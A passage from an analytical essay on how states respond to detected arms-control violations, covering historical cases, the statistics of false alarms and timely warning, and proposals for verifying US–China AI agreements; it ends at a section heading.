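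Koch and colleagues count Iraq as a case resolved by an enormously destructive war. But inspections and Iraq's own efforts to avoid being caught had eliminated nearly all of its banned weapons long before the invasion. The military threat also got inspectors back into the country in 2002. So detection backed by penalties achieved more in Iraq than that classification suggests. It did not create confidence that Iraq had disarmed, however, and the harshest response in any of the six cases came after most of the weapons were gone.

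### North Korea, 1992–2009

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but held off inspections until the United States decided in 1991 to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. It then signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and a denuclearization agreement with the South, and immediately violated both.

The crisis that followed ended in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework, which promised North Korea economic and energy benefits in return for compliance. In the fall of 2002 the United States learned that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment. The framework collapsed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

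The United States imposed some sanctions but relied mainly on talks that included China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. In September 2005 the talks produced an agreement much like the one that had just failed. After North Korea launched a series of missiles in July 2006, the Security Council passed its first resolution against the missile program. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon that October. The United States offered more concessions. In April 2009 North Korea left the talks and renounced all its agreements, and a month later it tested another nuclear weapon.

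North Korea resisted by using its violations to bargain. Each crisis led to a new negotiation in which it could ask for rewards in return for promises it had already broken. Kim Jong-Il, like Saddam, also believed his regime was at stake, which gave North Korea another advantage. The authors say both leaders sought compromise only under military threat, and only temporarily.

The responses failed by the study's standard, which is whether the violator returned to compliance, but they may still have caused some delay. Twelve years passed between the Agreed Framework and North Korea's first nuclear test, and nobody knows how soon it would have tested without the agreement. Delaying a weapon for several years has some value, even if the violator eventually gets it.

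### Russia's 9M729 missile, 2014–2019

The INF Treaty's ban covered ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had violated the ban with a new cruise missile, and it repeated the finding every year. Ryan's *After the INF Treaty* (2017) quotes the department's list of what it had told Moscow, including the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. In 2016 the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission, which had not met since 2003, and presented its evidence again. By February 2017, according to press reports, Russia had two battalions of the missile and had moved one of them to an operational base. Later that year an American official identified the missile as the 9M729.

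Russia denied the violation and made accusations of its own, mainly that launchers at an American missile defense site in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States said the launchers could not do so without changes, including to their software.

In 2015 the Obama administration was considering economic measures and a range of military options, but Koch and colleagues found no sign that it used any of them, at least publicly. Congress later authorized $58 million for research on a similar American missile, and the Trump administration decided to pursue a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines, partly in response. Russia still did not admit to the violation, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) reports that cooperation between the two countries and Russia's compliance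 with its other commitments have declined sharply since then.

Withdrawal hurts only a violator that values the treaty, and Russia apparently did not value the INF Treaty much. Russian leaders had been hinting since 2002 that they might leave it. In October 2017 President Putin said it had amounted to unilateral Soviet disarmament, because the United States had kept its sea- and air-launched missiles. Ending the treaty removed a limit he resented and let him blame Washington for its collapse. Russia also had a head start, having already deployed missiles when Congress began funding research on an American counterpart.

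### How snapback works, and Iran since 2025

A violator backed by a permanent member of the Security Council can normally expect to escape UN sanctions because of the veto, even if everyone else agrees that it cheated.

Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in 2015 along with the nuclear deal between Iran and seven other parties, reversed this. The UN's meeting record, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, explains the procedure. If a participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, the earlier UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council passes a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, so a single veto can restore the sanctions, rather than block them as it normally would.

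Snapback still requires a government to decide to start the process. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above what the deal allowed. France, Germany and Britain did not start the process until August 2025, about two months before the deal was due to expire. On 19 September the Council failed to extend sanctions relief, and on 27 September the sanctions returned. They include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on certain assets.

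The mechanism worked as its designers intended in that Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, but both countries denied that the sanctions were in force. They argued that the United States had abandoned the deal and the Europeans had violated it, so none of them had the right to use snapback. In their view, all UN sanctions on Iran ended when the deal expired in October 2025.

Russia and China have also kept the Council from supervising the sanctions. The sanctions committee needs a chair and a panel of experts to monitor how states carry them out. Arab News reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that a year after the committee's revival, it had not met and nobody had appointed the experts. The panel's mandate was due to run out on 27 September 2026. Extending it required a vote, although restoring the sanctions had not.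 The United States proposed an extension, which Russia and China vetoed, according to Gulf News in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much the sanctions hurt Iran. Governments that consider them binding can enforce them, and the United States has tightened its own sanctions. But without a functioning committee or experts, the Council does not get regular reports on who is breaking the embargo. Sanctions are also obligations that states may violate, so they too need monitoring and enforcement.

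Iran has not returned to compliance. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (The National, 2026) quotes Britain's ambassador as saying that IAEA inspectors have had no access to nuclear sites since June 2025, before the Europeans started snapback. France's ambassador said that Iran had more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten nuclear devices. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. By then Iran and the United States were exchanging military strikes. It is not clear what the Council could add, since it has already restored the old sanctions and Russia and China would probably veto new ones. On 1 October Washington was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor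 Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

The threat of snapback did not keep Iran within the deal's limits, but this is a poor test of automatic penalties. Iran had already lost much of the deal's benefit when the United States left and reimposed its sanctions, so it had less to lose from the return of UN sanctions.

### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Violation detected | Main response | How the violator resisted | Outcome |
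|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–1935 | Excess forces in the early 1920s, a rebuilt general staff by 1924, open rearmament in 1935 | Threats of occupation at first, later concessions | Secrecy, work abroad, partial compliance, bluff | The Allies stopped enforcing the treaty, and Germany rearmed |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1993 | Illegal radar, July 1983 | Six years of diplomatic pressure | A false explanation, then offers of trades | Moscow agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar |
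| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Nuclear program in 1991, biological program by 1995 | Sanctions, bombing in 1998, invasion in 2003 | Concealment, obstruction, winning over Council members | Almost all banned weapons gone, but confirmed only after the invasion |
| North Korea, 1992–2009 | Broken nuclear commitments from 1992, secret enrichment in 2002 | Mainly talks and benefits, with some sanctions | New promises, withdrawal, weapons tests | North Korea acquired nuclear weapons |
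| Russia's 9M729, 2014–2019 | Banned cruise missile, announced in 2014 | Accusations, weapons research, withdrawal | Denial and counteraccusations | Russia deployed the missile and the treaty ended |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Enrichment to 60 percent | UN sanctions restored by snapback | No access for inspectors, support from Russia and China | Unresolved in October 2026 |

Injured parties responded in all six cases, so "nothing" is the wrong answer to Iklé's question here. But the violator clearly returned to compliance only in the Krasnoyarsk case, and even that dispute took about as long to settle as such a radar took to build. Iraq is a partial success at best. The chance of *some* response after detection therefore seems high, but the chance of an effective one (*r*) seems much lower.

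Koch and colleagues suspect that unequal stakes matter most, and the German case seems to fit. Germany wanted to regain its place as a great power, while Britain and France had grown tired of enforcing the treaty by 1927.

However, the question pairs "stakes and resolve", and resolve is difficult to measure separately from the outcome. If Britain's failure to enforce Versailles is the evidence that it cared little, its lack of concern cannot also explain the failure. France is a better test because its stake was plainly high. It shared a border with Germany and had suffered terribly in the war, yet by 1926 it too was letting violations pass because it felt it could not act alone.

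The study also found that compliance is generally easier to enforce in bilateral agreements than in multilateral ones. The only success among its cases was also the only purely bilateral one. America's allies were unconvinced that the radar was part of a nationwide defense. According to the study, they probably would not have insisted on its removal for six years if they had been parties to the treaty. In the German and Iraqi cases, the violator exploited disagreements among the enforcers.

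The 9M729 dispute weakens this finding, because the INF Treaty's enforcement also depended on two governments and Russia still did not comply. Having only two parties makes it easier to decide on a response, since nobody else can veto it, but doesn't make the response more painful for the violator. Snapback has the same limitation, and in Iran's case opponents of the sanctions could still interfere with carrying them out.

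The most uncomfortable finding is that in three of the four cases the most effective pressure may have been the threat of military action. This seems to fit Iklé's view that sanctions need military measures behind them, although he mostly meant rearmament, while the threats that moved Germany and Iraq were of occupation or attack. Threatening a nuclear power in this way would be far more dangerous, and such threats played no part in the Soviet decision to dismantle the radar.

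### The deterred violations that nobody sees

A sample made up only of violations could be misleading. In a hypothetical set of 100 agreements, each has one party tempted to cheat. In 50 of them the other party has prepared a firm response, and 5 of the tempted parties cheat anyway. In the remaining 50 the other party has prepared nothing, and 25 cheat. Someone who studied only the 30 violations would find that the injured party was unprepared in 25 of them, or 83 percent. Preparation would look rare, and the researcher couldn't tell that it had cut cheating from 50 percent to 10 percent.

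The five who cheated despite a firm response would probably be the most determined of the tempted parties. Even a strong response might not change their behavior, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that strong responses don't work.

Koch and colleagues answered that very few arms control agreements have never been violated, so a sample of violations is not so unusual. New START was one of their few possible exceptions, and they were writing before Russia suspended its participation. But they should have counted states' decisions about whether to violate, not agreements. Most states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and we can learn little from the violations by Iraq and North Korea about how many of the others considered building a bomb and decided against it.

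The study has a second selection effect, which it does not discuss. It covers only disputes that had lasted for years, so that both sides' moves could be followed. This excludes any violation that the violator corrected within a few months of a complaint, the kind of case where detection would look most effective. The study also omits the South Korean and Taiwanese programs that American pressure ended in the 1970s.

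The National Institute for Public Policy, which published the study, is skeptical of arms control, and Payne was one of the study's two senior reviewers. The same three people chose the cases, wrote the questions and answered them. This background doesn't make the histories wrong, and the study includes facts that fit its conclusions poorly, such as how little Washington did to back up its demands over Krasnoyarsk. The background matters more for the judgments about which cases to include and what counts as success.

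The two later cases are also well-known violations, so they do not correct the selection problem. They do extend the study to the use of snapback, which the study could discuss only as a promise because nobody had yet used it against Iran in 2018.

### Whether Uppsala's data give a base rate

A base rate would show how often a detected violation meets an effective response. The obvious place to look for one is the arms control database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari explain in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the database's figure of 99 refers to verified compliance mechanisms, such as rights of inspection, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. People sometimes mistake it for the number of verified agreements. The second version of the database covers 128 agreements in all, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre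 (2026).

The figure would not provide a base rate even if it referred to agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists four datasets, which cover agreements, weapons and facilities, compliance mechanisms, and links between agreements. None is a dataset of violations or responses. The charts on the project's front page, *AMC Data*, include withdrawals, but counting these would not give the number of violations, since a state may withdraw without having cheated or cheat for years without withdrawing.

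Researchers have used the data mainly to study how states design verification. One analysis by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scores 31 agreements on how strong their verification is, to see whether more dangerous weapons get stricter systems. This helps in thinking about *p* but leaves *r* unknown.

To estimate *r*, someone would have to list detected violations, including minor ones that governments settled quietly, and record when each response took effect and what the violator did next. Failures to respond would be hard to count, because a government that doesn't want a confrontation may avoid establishing that there was a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to use their right to demand a special inspection when the suspected violator has a great-power patron. In those cases the unwillingness to respond prevents detection, so the violation would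 never appear on the list.

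## How the quality and timing of evidence affect the response

Unwillingness to respond can hinder detection, but the quality and timing of evidence also affect the response. A government that would act on firm evidence may do nothing if the evidence is weak or comes too late, so better monitoring can raise *r* as well as *p*. Some failures to respond that look like a lack of will may therefore result from poor monitoring.

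Perry (1977), who worked at RAND, made a similar argument about American treaties with the Soviet Union in *The Faces of Verification*. He argued that a democracy will struggle to start an arms buildup, let alone use force, while its officials still doubt that a violation has occurred, and that a patient violator leaves only small signs that appear slowly. He thought the United States needed early and unambiguous warning, and he expected "Assured Detection" to be as fundamental to deterrence in the 1980s as assured destruction had been in the 1960s.

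Iklé had seen part of this problem when he asked for evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial, since governments need public support to keep penalties in place. Evidence that convinces specialists can still fail to convince people who distrust the accuser. In the early 1980s, an American accusation convinced neither group.

### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, said in West Berlin that the Soviet Union had supplied fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia and was using them in Afghanistan. If he was right, Moscow had broken the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the 1972 convention banning biological and toxin weapons.

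Tucker's *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (2001) traces the charge to reports that began in 1975. The Hmong, a highland people the CIA had recruited to fight in Laos, were still resisting the new communist government. Refugees who reached Thailand described aircraft releasing an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain on the roofs. They said people then vomited, blistered, bled and died. By the end of 1981, the reports from Laos totaled 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths.

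The symptoms matched no known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military intelligence, suggested trichothecenes, toxins that molds produce on grain. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, then reported finding three of these toxins on leaf and stem fragments from Cambodia, and none on a control sample from outside the attack zone. American intelligence agencies reviewed the case in February 1982 and conceded that the evidence of a Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense," but called the case "thoroughly convincing." Laos and Vietnam kept United Nations investigators out, and that December the investigators reported that they could not call the allegations proven but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence either.

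By then a British defense scientist had examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials explained that the Soviets had added the pollen to keep the toxin in victims' lungs, and Watson called the result a "very clever, clever mixture." Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, did not believe it. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that he and others traced the pollen to plants common in Southeast Asia. They also found that no two spots, even on the same leaf, had the same mixture, which would be odd for a factory product, and that the grains were hollow, as if something had digested them. Distillations, a history of science magazine, points out that the Soviets would have had to import tons of predigested pollen from the region and then send it back as a weapon.

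Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, recognized the description as that of bee droppings. In March 1984 he and Meselson went to Thailand with a Thai specialist and watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, cover an acre or more with yellow spots. According to the newspaper report *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, one shower hit Meselson on the forehead. Villagers in eastern China had mistaken bee droppings for poison in 1976.

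Chemical tests also failed to support the charge. An American army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. British scientists found none in about 70 samples. Both laboratories had portions of the sample in which Minnesota had reported its highest reading, and neither could confirm that reading. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed in storage, and Tucker cites a naval researcher who found that they disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson answer that the pure toxins are stable and that no experiment appears to show them decaying under the laboratories' storage conditions.

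From late 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments went back to the witnesses. A man who had claimed to see chemical attacks on a village now said that others had told him about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, and had never seen one. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government never publicly acknowledged this finding. Meselson and Robinson learned of it from declassified telegrams.

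These two writers were parties to the dispute. The bee explanation accounts for the yellow samples, but it doesn't prove that nobody attacked the Hmong with chemicals. Some refugees described smoke of other colors. American officials also pointed out that similar accounts came from widely separated regions and often matched intelligence about military operations. But the US government had based its public case on the yellow material and the toxin tests, and neither held up when checked independently.

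At least fourteen countries ran their own investigations, and only Canada, Britain and France publicly endorsed the charge. Australia was openly skeptical. Most of the rest said nothing, which Tucker attributes to the Reagan administration's confrontational stance toward Moscow and to fears for arms control. By 2001 the United States had still not withdrawn its claims about Southeast Asia. Roberts describes the distrust that the charge left among friendly governments. He, or she, also describes similar doubts in the 1990s about American claims that Iran was pursuing banned weapons and that a pharmaceutical plant the United States had bombed in Sudan had been making them. It is hard to say how much of this later distrust came from yellow rain, because the later claims were also poorly supported.

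Barry Erlick, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, still believed the charge in 1996. He thought the Soviets had learned that they could block an investigation and so use toxins with impunity. If he was right, a serious violation went unpunished for lack of good evidence. If Meselson was right, poor evidence led to a false accusation that made later accusations less believable.

### How much to believe an alarm

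Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why evidence can be weak even when monitors catch nearly every violation. Suppose they start out thinking that there is a 5 percent chance that a state is cheating. Their system raises an alarm in 90 percent of cases where a state cheats and in 10 percent of cases where it complies. In 1,000 such cases, there will be 50 violations and 45 genuine alarms, but the 950 compliant cases will produce another 95 alarms. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are genuine, so an alarm means a 32 percent chance of a violation. In general, with a false alarm rate *f*, the chance is

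(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × *f*).

Cutting the false-alarm rate *f* from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the chance that an alarm means a violation to 83 percent. Improving detection helps far less. If the monitors caught every violation but *f* stayed at 10 percent, that chance would be 34 percent.

A government can spend heavily on raising *p* and still have evidence that persuades nobody. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, criticizes American officials for overlooking this. In 1979 the intelligence agencies rated their confidence in verification only by the chance of detecting a violation, and called it "high confidence" if that chance was 90 percent or more. O'Neill notes that a government could get a perfect score on that scale by declaring a violation every time, however weak the evidence.

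Requiring a second positive test can reduce false alarms as much as using one much more accurate test. Suppose two laboratories each detect 90 percent of real violations, have a 10 percent false alarm rate, and make their errors independently. When there is no violation, both will wrongly report one only 1 percent of the time. If 5 percent of the cases tested are violations, the chance of a violation when both tests are positive is 81 percent. But both will detect a real violation only 81 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for one laboratory alone.

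The yellow rain tests allow a similar calculation. According to a 1987 military intelligence report, the Minnesota laboratory had reported toxins in blood and urine samples from 24 of 146 control subjects, or 16 percent. With that false alarm rate, a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent prior probability of exposure, one positive test would mean a 22 percent chance of exposure. More positives would normally strengthen the case, but most of them could have had the same cause, either contamination in the laboratory, as Meselson and Robinson suspect, or moldy grain that villagers were eating.

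The starting probability of cheating matters too. O'Neill points out that two governments can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm if, for example, the accuser already thought there was an even chance of cheating while its ally put the chance at 5 percent.

| Chance of a violation before the alarm | After an alarm, with 10% false alarms | After an alarm, with 1% false alarms |
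|---|---|---|
| 5% (the ally) | 32% | 83% |
| 50% (the accuser) | 90% | 99% |

With the poorer verification system, the accuser is nearly certain of a violation and wonders why its ally will not act, while the ally thinks the accuser is probably wrong. Neither is being irrational or timid. Better evidence narrows their disagreement, which matters a great deal when a response needs a coalition.

O'Neill also reaches a more surprising conclusion. If the other side knows that verification has improved, it is less likely to cheat, so an alarm is more likely to be false. Suppose the prior probability of a violation is 30 percent under an old system that detects 80 percent of violations and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of cases without one. An alarm then means a 77 percent chance of a violation. A new system raises the detection rate to 95 percent, lowers the false alarm rate to 5 percent,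 and deters enough cheating to reduce the prior to 5 percent. An alarm now means only a 50 percent chance of a violation, even though the new system is more accurate.

This complicates the objection that better evidence makes a response more likely. A government with the new system might reasonably respond to a smaller share of alarms, and an observer could mistake its caution for weak will. That caution could also encourage cheating again if potential violators came to count on it.

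### How sure a government needs to be

O'Neill describes the decision to accuse in terms of what each outcome is worth to the injured party. To simplify his version, let *A* be what a government gains by acting against a real violator instead of ignoring it, and *F* what it loses by acting against an innocent state instead of leaving it alone. It should act when the chance of a violation is above

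*F* / (*A* + *F*).

If *A* and *F* are equal, the government needs to be more than 50 percent sure. It would ignore an alarm that meant a 32 percent chance of a violation and act on one that meant 83 percent, so cutting false alarms would change its response even if its willingness to act stayed the same. But if a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, perhaps because the accused is a major trading partner, the threshold is 90 percent and even the 83 percent alarm is not enough. If acting against even a proven violator would leave the government worse off, *A* is negative and no evidence will be enough.

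Governments rarely admit to being in that last position. They find it easier to say that the evidence is inconclusive, as Roberts suspected some of America's partners of doing. A government can keep saying this for a long time, since almost any intelligence finding leaves room for another question.

The accuser often makes this easier by keeping its evidence secret to protect its sources, a problem Perry also raised. SIPRI's 1985 study describes a dispute over Soviet missile tests in which Washington complained that Moscow was encrypting data the United States needed to verify a treaty. Soviet officials asked exactly which data the Americans needed and were missing. The Americans were reluctant to answer because doing so would have revealed how their monitoring worked and where its limits were. Evidence that satisfies an intelligence agency may therefore never reach the allies or the public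 whose support a response needs.

Political leaders can also lower the standard of proof when they want to accuse. The SIPRI study argues that intelligence agencies tend to report whatever fits the views of the people at the top. In the 1970s, American officials filtered out ambiguous signs and concluded that Moscow was essentially complying. Under Reagan, they read similar signs as systematic cheating. The study suggests having a group inside each agency argue against the prevailing view, but warns that political pressure could corrupt this too. Such a group would have been useful in the yellow rain investigation, where officials dismissed or withheld contrary findings for years.

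### Warning in time to respond

Good evidence is of little use if it comes after the violator has what it wanted. Perry made this point about new missiles, which take years to develop. A state caught after it has partly deployed its missiles might do about as well as one that is never caught. In the earlier model, *p* should therefore be the chance of detecting a violation while a response can still make a difference.

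When the Senate was considering the INF Treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and so deny the other side the benefit. O'Neill reports that the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations had also wanted a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. Krass, who wrote the SIPRI study, likewise thought a workable standard had to rest on detecting militarily significant violations, since no system could be guaranteed to detect every violation.

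The definition lets a government calculate how early it must detect a violation from how long its response will take. Suppose that a violator needs 36 months to build enough illegal missiles to matter. The injured party needs 6 months to confirm the violation, 6 to decide what to do and 15 to deploy a countermeasure. That takes 27 months in all, so it must detect the violation within the first 9. If it prepares the countermeasure in advance and can deploy it in 5 months, it has 19 months to detect the violation. Preparing the response can therefore make up for slower monitoring. The same calculation applies to AI agreements, although the periods may be much shorter.

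Tolerating small violations seems reasonable if large ones are hard to hide. The SIPRI study mocks an American scenario in which the Soviet Union hides 500 long-range missiles, each 25 to 30 meters long, in ordinary-looking sheds around the country. Too many people would have to keep the secret for too long. But the study concedes that fairly small violations could become significant if arsenals were very small. It also found no agreement, even within the United States, on the military doctrine needed to decide which violations are significant. A government that does not want to respond could always call a violation too small to matter.

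The American strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter, whose writings are collected in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), applied a similar test to civilian nuclear power. They asked whether inspections could give "timely warning," meaning that others would learn a country was diverting material to weapons early enough to stop it. In his 1976 article "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules," Albert Wohlstetter argued that a country could lawfully stockpile plutonium already separated from used reactor fuel, and so come very close to a bomb before it broke any rules. Inspectors might then promptly discover that material had been taken and still be too late. He proposed restricting the material, because better inspections could not restore the lost time.

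The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a diversion faster when the material is closer to use in a weapon. For each material, it estimates a conversion time, roughly how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a bomb, and sets a timeliness goal to match.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound such as oxide | 1 month |
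| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency can relax some of these goals for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

Nitze and the Wohlstetters count the time needed to respond. The agency bases its detection goals on how quickly a violator could finish, but the goals leave little or no time to respond before then. With plutonium metal, a state could finish the components almost three weeks before the one-month goal expires. Even with used fuel, an inspector who meets the three-month goal may report the diversion just as the state completes the work, and the agency's board, the Security Council and national governments would only then begin to discuss it. The goals can still deter a state that fears early discovery or needs much longer to build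 the rest of the weapon, but they do not ensure that anyone could stop a state that is otherwise ready.

Critics of these standards also point out that a timely warning can go unused. Sometimes nobody recognizes it. Roberta Wohlstetter found that before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American officials had the relevant signals but could not pick them out from "a plethora of irrelevant ones." This is a failure of evidence that fewer false alarms would help prevent. In other cases, officials understand the warning but do not act on it. American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar well before Moscow could have finished it, yet the radar stood for years. Roberts likewise blames the failures in Iraq and North Korea on enforcers who lacked the capability or the will to act.

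### When evidence is the problem and when will is

A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a government would respond if it were certain of a violation. If it would, then *A* is positive and better evidence can raise the government's estimate of the chance of a violation above its threshold. This is most likely when the accused state is secretive, the banned activity looks much like a permitted one and the response depends on allies who start out doubtful. In such cases, funding a second laboratory or an impartial inspectorate may deter violations more than threatening harsher penalties.

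If a government would not respond even to a confession, better evidence will not help. Remedies have to make responding more worthwhile for that government, for example through a less burdensome response, support from allies or a penalty that takes effect unless someone stops it. If the violator can finish before anyone could respond, even a government that is certain of the violation and willing to act will be too late, so the agreement has to ban an earlier step.

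Many governments fall in between, and their threshold for acting depends on the response they are considering. Asking privately for an explanation does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a 32 percent chance of a violation may justify it. Broad sanctions might be justified only if the chance is 83 percent or more. A government that considers only severe responses will do nothing about weak evidence, even though it could have used a mild response to get better evidence.

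Objections to evidence are harder to interpret after an accusation, when everyone knows who would bear the burden of responding. The parties could agree beforehand which laboratories will test a sample, how many must confirm the result and what level of proof will trigger which response. If a government then rejects a result that meets those terms, it probably lacks the will to respond. But a government that rejects a result falling short of them may still be willing to act on stronger evidence. Most of Washington's allies could fairly have rejected the yellow rain evidence on such grounds.

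## What AI treaty proposals say should follow a detected violation

Governments need an agreement in which to specify, in advance, the standard of proof for a violation and the response to it. The United States and China have so far agreed on little about AI beyond a few principles and a promise to talk. Most proposals for stronger agreements come from researchers, who differ in how much they say about violations.

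### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to add a communication channel for AI incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) says the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

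Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." The Chinese state news agency described Xi's position more loosely, saying he wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

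None of these reports mentions inspections or any consequence for breaking a pledge. The pledge on military decisions would also be hard to monitor, since an outside observer usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose a target.

The incident channel could still be useful. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A prompt warning might keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but a government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident.

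Neither government seems close to accepting more. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

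### The case for working on detection first

Scher and Thiergart (2024) deliberately leave enforcement out of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that studies the risks of advanced AI. They assume that leaders are committed to cooperating, and ask how the United States and China could check on each other when a government with ample resources is trying to cheat. Inspectors would have to find the specialized AI chips and show that nobody is using them for a large training run, the computation that produces a new model. If the parties also wanted to test each other's models, they would have to confirm that they were testing the real ones.

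One reason to begin with detection is that its methods take a long time to develop. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centers right away, but the two authors judge that the vast majority of their methods need years of research first. One particularly promising method, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its computations, might take up to two years to design and test. A sanctions clause takes less time to write, so researchers who expect leaders to suddenly want an agreement have good reason to start with the engineering.

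Verification may also determine whether states sign an agreement at all. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, because it could fall behind if it held back alone. Scher and Thiergart similarly think good verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before.

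The test ban talks only partly support this. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to identify. Seismologists had largely solved that problem by the early 1970s, which removed an objection to a full ban, but the superpowers still did not want one and kept testing underground for about two more decades.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. A full version of any one could work alone. Because the methods are largely independent, a violation detected by several of them would be much harder to dispute than one detected by a single test, which could make a response more likely. The methods that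 rely on people could start soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

They also suggest that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation. An accuser would then need to prove only that inspectors could not get in, which is much easier than proving what was inside. This would stop governments from using weak evidence as an excuse, but it would not make unwilling governments respond. Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025 is public knowledge, and they still have no access.

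The weakness of the detection-first approach is its assumption that leaders are committed. Scher and Thiergart need this assumption because, without committed leaders, no state would let foreign inspectors into its data centers. But leaders who are willing to sign an agreement and allow inspections may not be willing to punish a partner three years later. Iklé thought that leaders who had staked their reputations on an agreement might be especially slow to say that it had failed.

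### When improving one part weakens another

Progress on one part of AI verification can make other parts harder. Scher and Thiergart expect that without any limits, companies will train their largest models in a few big data centers, which are relatively easy to monitor. If a treaty prohibited such training runs, a cheat would probably spread the work over many sites, perhaps with only a few thousand chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

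Greater access would also let inspectors learn more, but it could do the same for a spy. It is hard to tell what a chip is doing from its power consumption alone. Temporarily letting inspectors see some of the code would make this easier, but the code is among the things a state most wants to protect. A device that intercepts data passing between chips carries a similar risk, because a rival that tampered with it could use it to spy on the state that installed it.

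A state that turns inspectors away could be hiding a violation or protecting its secrets, and other states may be unable to tell which. Under a rule that treats refusal as a violation, both kinds of state would face the same accusation. Baker and colleagues want systems that confirm compliance without revealing the underlying data, which would remove secrecy as a reason to refuse inspection. If such systems work, they would make violations easier to detect and a response easier to justify.

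### Whether penalties keep states from joining

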